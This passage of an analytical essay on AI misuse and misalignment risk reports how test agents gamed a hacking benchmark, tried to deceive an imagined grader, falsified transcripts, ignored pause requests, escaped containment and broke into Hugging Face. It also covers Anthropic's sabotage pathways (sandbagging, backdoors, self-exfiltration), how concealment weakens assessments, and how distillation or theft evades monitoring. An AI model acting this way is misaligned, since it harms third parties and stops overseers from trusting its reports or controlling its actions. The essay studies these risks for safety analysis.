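| Ten accomplices, no model | 60% |
| Two accomplices, hosted model, *d* = 50% | 45% |
| Two accomplices, hosted model, *d* = 10% | 81% |
| Two accomplices, model that nobody monitors | 90% |

In general, if a model replaces *k* accomplices who would each expose the plot with probability *q*, the plotters gain secrecy only if *d* is less than 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. In this example, that threshold is about 34%. If each accomplice had only a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the threshold would be about 8%, so even fairly weak monitoring would make the plotters more likely to be exposed than if they had relied on people.

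The espionage campaign probably belongs with the second set of figures. A state that employs spies has little reason to fear that they will report it to its targets. The group's use of Claude let Anthropic, an American company, observe its work and warn the victims and the authorities. If Anthropic identified the group correctly, the group gained speed and scale but lost some secrecy. A small terrorist group that has to recruit outsiders would gain more from needing fewer people.

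The calculation assumes that accomplices could well expose a plot. Aum's long survival showed that they are an unreliable means of detection when they are loyal or frightened, or when nobody acts on what they reveal. A group in that position might gain more from the skills a model supplies than from a lower chance of a leak.

Accomplices can also notice things that a model cannot. Someone who works beside the plotters for months sees deliveries, overhears conversations and may work out what the project is for. A model knows only what its user tells it about the project and what it finds through its tools. This difference may shrink as models take on larger tasks, because users will have to reveal more of the project and stronger models are better at inferring its purpose. Whether a model then refuses or alerts anyone depends on its training and the safeguards around it.

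### The records a hosted model leaves

A company that hosts a model can keep an exact record of what a user asked and what the model did. Anthropic used such records to map the espionage campaign in ten days, and to search eleven months of contractor conversations after its filters had failed. People who help with a plot may write nothing down. Danzig and colleagues had to piece together much of what Aum did from its members' memories, years later.

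An AI company can use records to stop a plot only if it keeps them and examines them in time. Some customers use Claude under terms that prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. The company is now moving towards keeping data for 30 days for its most capable models, because a hacking campaign or a weapons project may be recognisable only from many requests over time. It says it caught several attacks on its customers only in this way. ai.rud.is describes this as a standard argument in computer security but predicts that some heavily regulated customers will leave. Danzig and colleagues estimated that a biological weapon takes months to make, so a 30-day record would cover only part of such a project at any one time. Investigators who examine the records after a contagious disease has spread may identify the culprit, but too late to prevent the harm.

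Stricter monitoring also hurts honest users. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology filter because the filter was blocking too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the new version still generally blocks harmful content and research that could be used for both good and harm. Blocking all biology requests would be safer, but scientists would find the model useless and might move to one with weaker safeguards.

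It is hard to estimate how many cases of misuse companies miss from the number they catch. If a company knows of ten cases, there may have been ten attempts, all of which it detected, or a hundred, of which it detected a tenth. Until recently, the public did not even know how many cases companies had caught in biology. Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, quotes Anthropic's statement that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of this kind. Anthropic's September report then described several cases, and according to the radio station WDBO, someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. The earlier lack of public reports was therefore weak evidence that nobody was trying.

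### Models that nobody monitors

An attacker who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company. Some developers publish models for anyone to download, and then cannot see what users ask, keep the filters switched on, close accounts or take back the copies. This reduces *d* to zero in the calculation above, and the plotters can replace accomplices with the model without giving anyone else a chance to notice.

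How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. ai.rud.is describes GLM 5.3, which is freely available, as equal to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, but gives no evidence. If downloadable models are weaker, an attacker who uses one to avoid leaving a record with a company gets less help. That protection is probably temporary, because downloadable models also improve. An ability whose use a company can monitor today may later be available in downloadable models, where nobody monitors its use, unless their developers manage to leave it out.

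Someone can also use a hosted model to create an unmonitored one through distillation, which means collecting a large number of the model's answers and training another model on them. The copy may have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, which was Zvi's main worry about the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats distillation as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copy becomes measurably better at high-risk work in programming, hacking or biology. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's defences clearly reduced the gains in programming and hacking, but that the results for biology were mixed. In mid-July 2026, the defences covered only Fable 5.

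A thief who stole the model itself would not need to copy its abilities. Anthropic says its security is not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers, and that no leading developer has security at that level. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes other routes to unsupervised use. Better monitoring of ordinary customers may therefore lead the most capable attackers to steal a model, after which the company could not monitor how they use it.

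An attacker who uses an unmonitored model might still be detected in other ways. A large model needs powerful computers, which the attacker has to buy or rent. Making a biological weapon also requires materials and a place to work, and a hacker leaves traces on the victim's network. But suppliers and victims can notice these signs only after the attacker has begun to act, while an AI company might see the plan earlier, when the attacker discusses it with the model.

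## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In the attacks described so far, a person intended the attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other account, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, and was based on six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report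 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the dates they could examine. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had to let AI agents read most of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors but not lying, and were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. Their counts are therefore approximate.

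### The test and the early signs

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw does not allow what the task requires. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

OpenAI turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had often cheated in METR's tests.

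The trouble had started two months earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not get a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents for it. It put the note in an internal store of software packages that many agents could reach. Others found the note and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had found a way onto the internet through the same store. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI repaired the faults it had found and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. It resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

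### From a message board to a break-in

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a new request for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the new board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Submitting these flags would have earned them full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their transcripts to see how they had found the flag. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

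The agents organised this work themselves. One agent inherited the notes of another that was running out of time, then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this agent. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. When one hesitated, another told it that its sacrifice would "save hundreds".

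The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records that would show how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that someone had left exposed online. The next morning the same agent found a way to read private files, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 took part in all.

According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level control in several parts of the company's network. They ran code on 41 of its machines and took four private code repositories, some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

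On 19 July, other agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, a group of connected computers that OpenAI used to run its agents' test environments. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the software store. Their actions may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal network to the internet, though OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

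### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the main motive was more often to understand the grader. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or transcripts. An AI made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them closely.

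Either motive amounts to cheating on a test, but an agent that only wanted the answers could have stopped after getting them. These agents had a correct flag within hours and continued for days because they thought the flag alone would not satisfy the grader.

They also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would mean manipulating a real person. But the investigators found no agent that told a human what was going on, and at most six that considered it.

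### Discovery and the lawsuit

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's network started the investigation that led back to its own agents. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported the break-in to the police and changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

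On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law, and he wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and that the company stonewalled state investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has published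 detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

OpenAI also says that its commercial products have protections that the test lacked. In early experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that surround its models in those products made attacks on outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundred times rarer. This is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but less so about research, because a company usually has its most capable models before anyone else does and tests them with some protections removed.

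### Which premises held

The case fits the premise of intent least well of the five. Nobody wanted a catastrophe, and achieving the goal of passing a hacking test would not be catastrophic.

The agents clearly had skill and access. They found several flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and they turned very limited permissions into control of machines at two companies. Their numbers also helped a great deal. If 700 agents each have an independent 1% chance of getting past some obstacle, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^700, or more than 99.9%. On a shared board, one success is enough for all of them. Copies of one model probably have similar blind spots, so the true figure would be lower. Still, this resembles the free retries in the twenty-step example, except that the attempts run at the same time.

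By the same arithmetic, a human conspiracy of this size would be almost impossible to keep secret. If 700 people each had a 1% chance of exposing a plot, the chance that none of them did would be less than 0.1%. The agents were much more reliable accomplices, partly because they had no obvious way to report anything and partly because they were inclined to help one another. If the company hosting the agents isn't watching, a plotter who replaces people with agents may therefore gain more secrecy than the earlier example of ten accomplices suggested. But the agents also left a nearly complete written record of their reasoning.

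OpenAI failed for ten days in July to notice what its agents were doing to another company and to parts of its own network. The agents did hide some of their activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small and obvious tests. The agents aimed these efforts at the grader they imagined. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people, and OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its own graders and monitors use. Staff had also seen the message board in May and again in June. The long delay is therefore stronger evidence about OpenAI's oversight than about the agents' ability to act covertly.

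Neither account shows a plan to gain lasting power. The closest evidence of one is that 66 of the 100 sampled agents showed a general interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure, and some pursued access with no clear use for their own task. An AI that wanted power would do this too, but the agents' reasoning kept returning to the test, and both companies regained control by replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because this was outside the agreed scope.

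### Unnoticed cases at Anthropic

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that, according to METR, Anthropic had described incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their restrictions to cheat on tasks. METR itself had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

Anthropic later searched its own records and found evaluations in which its models had unintended internet access, as well as a few real intrusions that had gone unnoticed. It then changed its risk rating. These cases were smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but they bear more directly on the fourth premise, because Anthropic learned of them only by looking, whereas OpenAI's agents eventually set off an alarm and had a victim that complained. The number of incidents that companies had reported before July was therefore a poor guide to how many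 had happened. The search also suggests that the access premise can be met by accident, when somebody forgets to put up a barrier.

### What single models can do since July

The attack depended on hundreds of agents working together, but a more recent test suggests that later models need much less help. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. This one imitated a company with hardened defences, and the institute had not planted a way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

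GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for a small part of the July attack, never succeeded on this network. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. The institute says the new result supports OpenAI's decision to rate the cyber capabilities of both Astra models Critical, its highest rating.

The test was easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result is therefore strong evidence about the models' skill but almost no evidence about their ability to avoid detection, since nobody was trying to detect them. Hugging Face did have defenders, who noticed the July intruders and shut them out within days. The test was not designed to show whether an Astra model could finish before such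 defenders reacted, which is the more important question.

### A warning or a mess

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last such warning people get. On this reading, an agent can do serious harm without wanting power or disliking anyone, if it has a goal, is skilled enough to pursue it through other people's property, and cares too little about doing so. This supports Zvi's complaint that a threat model built around intended harm is too narrow. The argument that AI could be dangerous also depends less on the treacherous turn, because an agent that has never had a secret aim may still break into a company.

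The same events can also be seen as signs of confusion. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get past a check that did not exist, even though they already had answers that would have earned full marks. They crashed their own runs in failed experiments, overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent. OpenAI concludes that all this effort did not improve their scores. It is hard to imagine agents like these carrying out a patient plan to take over a country.

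The best-developed case for expecting this kind of failure comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To measure this, they gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats in every attempt, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. With squared error,

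error = bias² + variance,

and they define incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. A model that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of 0, while one whose mistakes cancel out on average has an incoherence of 1.

They applied this to several leading reasoning models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that minimises a mathematical function, so that they could compare each model's behaviour with a known goal. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its failures became. Larger models were usually more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no better and sometimes worse. In the small trained models, increasing size reduced bias faster than variance, so the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The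 researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

The findings give reason to doubt that a smarter model is automatically a better planner. But most of the errors in the study were wrong answers, and a model may pursue a goal consistently even if its answers to a physics question vary. The models tested were also weaker than those of late 2026.

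Whether the Hugging Face incident fits the study depends on which agents one counts. If joining the misconduct is an error of 1, staying out is 0, and a share *p* of agents joins, then the average squared error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence, the variance divided by the average squared error, is therefore 1 − *p*. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the message board. If the total was 20,000, then *p* was 6% and incoherence was 94%, which looks like a rare accident. But of 533 agents that were on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack, so incoherence among them was below 10%. The agents had different tasks and time limits, so this is only a rough use of a measure designed for repeated attempts at one task.

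The difference between the two figures is probably due to communication. An agent working alone might respond to an impossible task in many ways, most of them harmless. Agents that read the message board tended to do what the others were doing. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts by a model reduces incoherence, because errors that point in different directions cancel out. The message board may have had a similar effect on actions, as agents copied methods that worked and dropped those that didn't.

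OpenAI found that agents that did more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board. The study would not lead one to expect this, since longer work made this kind of misconduct more common rather than more random. OpenAI later discovered that, while training the research model, it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for improvised communication, and that the more serious forms of both had increased as training went on. This is a likely explanation, because a habit that training has reinforced is closer to bias than to variance.

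The incident therefore fits the study's prediction of an industrial accident better than the explanation behind that prediction. The agents had no steady aim beyond the test and made many foolish mistakes, but hundreds of them made the same central mistake and pursued it competently for days. Erratic agents can still be dangerous if there are enough of them and they share what works. They have not shown that they can keep a plan going for months against people trying to stop it, which seizing a state would require.

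## Anthropic's risk reports and the ability to hide

OpenAI learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face from an alarm and from a victim. A company that gives its models much of its own work needs to judge earlier whether they could do serious harm without the company noticing. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several safety cases on this question, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Between the first report and August 2026, its rating of the risk rose only one step, from "very low" to "low". The argument behind the rating changed much more, because the models became able to do more of what a saboteur would need to do.

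### The pilot report and Opus 4.6

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for later obligations under the company's scaling policy. It covered actions Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take on their own that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) described six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm.

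Anthropic thought the evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to work very reliably for a long time without being detected, but less about harms a model could cause in a single action. This fits the twenty-step example, in which a short plan is far more likely to succeed than a long one with the same odds per step. Even in 2025, safety depended on monitoring as well as on the limits of models' abilities. Bowman said that models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. He also thought the traditional approach, which treats capability, alignment and control as three separate pillars, was inadequate for the models of the time.

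Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, gave the same rating of very low but not negligible. According to METR's (2026) review of the report, Anthropic argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with a dangerous aim that it pursued consistently across situations. Anthropic had also looked for such an aim and found no evidence of one. This search, called an alignment assessment, combined simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring of its early use and testing by outsiders. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such an aim from the assessment.

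The claim about hiding is an unusual kind of inability argument because it concerns the model's supposed inability to conceal an intention to cause harm. If the claim is right, a search for bad intentions is worth trusting. Anthropic's first company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, opened with much the same claims.

METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, and for the first review it could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text. METR agreed that the risk was low but wanted deeper analysis. The model might have recognised some of the tests, which would weaken the alignment assessment, and some misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed.

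### The turning point in April 2026

In April Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but rated its risk as higher than that of earlier models, though still very low. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, repeats the company's explanation that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. People also used this model with less supervision than any earlier one.

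Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers six pathways to later harm. Anthropic wrote that the model might be able to carry out every task on these pathways if it had enough computing time, no monitoring, and the freedom to fail and try again. The company therefore generally stopped relying on limits to the model's abilities, except its limited reliability and limited ability to act covertly.

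Those conditions correspond to an extreme case of the twenty-step example. When the chance of detection *c* is zero and the actor can retry indefinitely, the formula for completing a step becomes *s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)), which equals 1 for any *s* above zero. An actor that nobody watches therefore eventually finishes any plan, as long as it has some chance of completing each step. Aum's biological programme seems to have contained a step the group had no chance of completing. Anthropic was conceding that Mythos Preview might not meet such a step on these six pathways.

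The rest of the inability argument concerned whether the model could hide and get things right the first time. Anthropic studied whether Mythos Preview could reason about a task without writing its reasoning down, keep a secret while working, and act carefully and decisively. The company had little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning fully shows how it reaches its answers. But written reasoning still helped Mythos Preview with hard tasks, so the model should be significantly worse at carrying out a plan it kept out of the text. When testers gave it a secret side task, it avoided detection slightly more often than earlier models had, but still rarely.

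These tests could mislead in either direction. None of them reproduced the actual steps of a pathway. They may have been unrealistically hard, because the instructions stated the secret, which made the model more likely to reveal it by accident. But Anthropic also could not rule out that the model deliberately did badly, since it could probably tell that it was taking a test.

Anthropic also drew confidence from its experience with earlier models. If any of them had consistently pursued a dangerous aim, it would expect warning signs to have appeared during heavy use, and it had seen none. It gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases. It also considered a model that decides it cannot risk getting caught and does nothing noticeable for many months, which is close to Bostrom's treacherous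 turn. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because they were too poor at hiding to arrive at that strategy without some visible failures.

The company's oversight had been uneven, however. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky Mythos Preview was when it first chose to use the model internally. The most concerning behaviour in that early period appeared during complex real work, not in the tests meant to find it. In about 8% of training episodes, a technical error had also exposed the model's written reasoning to the program that scored the model. As METR argued in OpenAI's case, pressure on a model's reasoning during training may teach it to conceal its intentions, and Anthropic did not know whether the error had this effect. It judged that its mistakes posed no significant safety risk with this model, but that the same rigour would not be enough for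 more capable ones.

### How the August report divides the risk

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model that Anthropic calls Model 2 and kept for internal use. The report lists eight pathways for misalignment, the same eight that SOFX, a news site, lists for the Opus 4.6 report. The April update had left out the last two because few people outside the company could use Mythos Preview.

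| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Do worse work than it could, across many tasks |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Sabotage particular results or decisions |
| Backdoors in code | Leave hidden weaknesses that help later misaligned models |
| Poisoned training data | Corrupt the data that shapes later models |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself out of the company and operate on its own |
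| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without its knowledge |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | Sabotage the work of other well-funded AI companies |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | Distort the decisions of officials who rely on it |

None of these pathways is itself a catastrophe, but each is something a model could do that would make a later catastrophe more likely, perhaps one caused by a more powerful model. In April Anthropic gave priority to actions that could greatly increase the likelihood of such a catastrophe, for example by half or more. This makes the skill premise easier to satisfy, because a model that can complete one step that helps a successor does not need the skill to carry out a whole seizure of power. The government pathway comes closest to the seizure of a state, although here officials keep their posts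 and make worse decisions because they trust a model.

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic treats the risk as a product of three factors:

risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm × share of the harm not mitigated.

Known misalignment is the kind that people have already seen. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model across a wide range of situations without anyone having found it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular situations. Anthropic describes the factors in words and gives no numbers:

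| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | No separate estimate | Low, allowing for probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Anthropic also has to address risks outside this table. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways in its threat modelling leave out little that matters. Little more than careful thought can support this claim, and the July break-in at Hugging Face does not closely fit any of the eight pathways. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment into a model, since this would be difficult and few people would want to.

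### Why the other claims depend on Claim 1

Most of the entries in the table depend on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, although the table does not list it. For example, Claim 2 concerns the harm from known misalignment. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but as far as it can tell only to succeed at the task they were doing, and it has found no evidence of covert misalignment. If models could hide their worst behaviour, the known cases would be only those they had failed to hide, and would be a poor guide to the rest.

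Claim 3 rests on a lack of evidence for misalignment. Earlier models showed no pervasive misalignment in heavy use, and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave did so in obvious ways. Anthropic knew of no strong reason why its training would produce hidden aims, and its alignment assessment found none. These checks are less independent than they look, because a sufficiently capable deceiver could have evaded almost all of them. Anthropic makes similar arguments for Claim 4 with less confidence, because misbehaviour that appears only in rare situations is harder to find. It adds that a successful plan would require a model to get many things right, which current models probably can't do.

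The reasoning behind Claim 5 is a chain. A misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff could then limit the damage. Suppose there are *n* attempts, each has a chance *m* of happening under monitoring, and monitors catch a share *d* of those they see. The chance of catching at least one is

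1 − (1 − *md*)^*n*.

With invented values of 0.8 for *m* and 0.4 for *d*, a model that makes ten attempts has a 98% chance of being detected, while a model that makes only one has a 32% chance. If better concealment cuts *d* to 0.04, the chance of detection over ten attempts falls to 28%. Detection must also come before the damage is permanent, so Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible threats. It expects these mainly from a model that escapes or keeps running inside the company unnoticed.

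Anthropic is least confident about Claim 6, which covers the worst case, in which a model is misaligned nearly everywhere and nobody has found out. The company says only that it is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm then, and it relies mostly on Claim 3 to show that this case is improbable.

Claim 1 then needs support of its own. A test of a model's ability to hide is weak evidence if the model may also be hiding that ability, as Anthropic acknowledged about its April tests. The history of earlier models is probably the best way to avoid this problem. It is reasonable to argue that if the ability to conceal grows gradually, a model that is just acquiring it should fail visibly at first. But the limitations Anthropic listed in August include the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow.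 Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. Claude may well have found mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval could not support Claim 1, since a model that was good at hiding would have reason to approve.

### What a clean record is worth

The reply to Danaher was that the value of good behaviour as evidence depends on how well a model can hide. A company is uncertain about that too and has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous aim before anyone examines it. An assessment never raises a false alarm. If the model is poor at hiding, the assessment misses a dangerous aim 5% of the time, and if the model is good at hiding, 95% of the time. Let *q* be the chance that the model is good at hiding, whatever its aims. A dangerous model then passes with probability

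*h* = 0.05(1 − *q*) + 0.95*q*,

and after a clean result the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.1*h* / (0.1*h* + 0.9).

| Chance the model is good at hiding (*q*) | Chance it is dangerous after a clean result | Share of that danger from good hiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 28% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 68% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 89% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 95% |

If a company is certain its model cannot hide, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 0.6%, and a second clean result, from an independent assessment, could lower it to 0.03%. If the company has a 10% doubt about hiding, the first result lowers the chance only to 1.5%, and the second would lower it only to 1.0%. Past a certain point, then, evidence about whether models can hide is more useful than another clean result.

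The last column matters for Anthropic's practice of multiplying factors. When *q* is 10%, about two-thirds of the remaining danger comes from models that are good at hiding, which the monitors in Claim 5 are least likely to stop. Suppose safeguards fail to prevent 10% of the harm from poor hiders and 90% of the harm from good ones. Averaged over all models, safeguards fail to prevent 18% of the harm, and multiplying that by 1.5% gives a risk of about 0.3%. But among the dangerous models that passed the assessment, safeguards fail to prevent about 64% of the harm, and the risk is about 1%. A company that multiplied the averages would underestimate its risk by a factor of three and a half.

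### From "very low" to "low"

As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August but did not raise any of its ratings above "low". The company thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change seems to reflect greater uncertainty more than the discovery of a dangerous aim. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic was less confident that severe misalignment would be obvious if it arose by accident, and it had also just found intrusions by its own models.

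Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard these incidents were to find. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

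These transcripts were in Anthropic's own records, and no model had hidden them. Even if Claim 1 is entirely true, the company could still miss what its models do, because Claim 5 also depends on somebody looking in the right place. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic with a similar complaint. The earliest incident that Anthropic had described to the office went undetected for about three months, and the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The office saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incident. The January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

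In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two flaws in the models: they had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI's agents had similar flaws. A model can have either flaw without a secret aim, so these cases are stronger evidence against Anthropic's estimate of the harm from known misalignment than against Claim 1.

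On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute announced that Mythos 5 had misbehaved in one of its hacking tests, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the rating in its August report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for this test.

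A single step on Anthropic's risk scale may not mean much. Anthropic judged the alignment risk to be low in one version of the Mythos 5 system card and very low in another. Both versions use the word "remains", which implies that the risk had not changed.

### What outsiders could check

Reviewers can test a safety case only as far as the company lets them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August argument on METR's behalf. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. People who see only the written argument can judge whether its conclusions follow from Claim 1, but they have little means of checking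 whether Claim 1 is true.

METR had much more access, and used extensive private data, when it reviewed the same report's section on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement concerns a different risk, so it does not show that the misalignment rating was wrong. It does suggest that reviewers who see the underlying data can disagree with Anthropic on points they would have accepted from a written summary.

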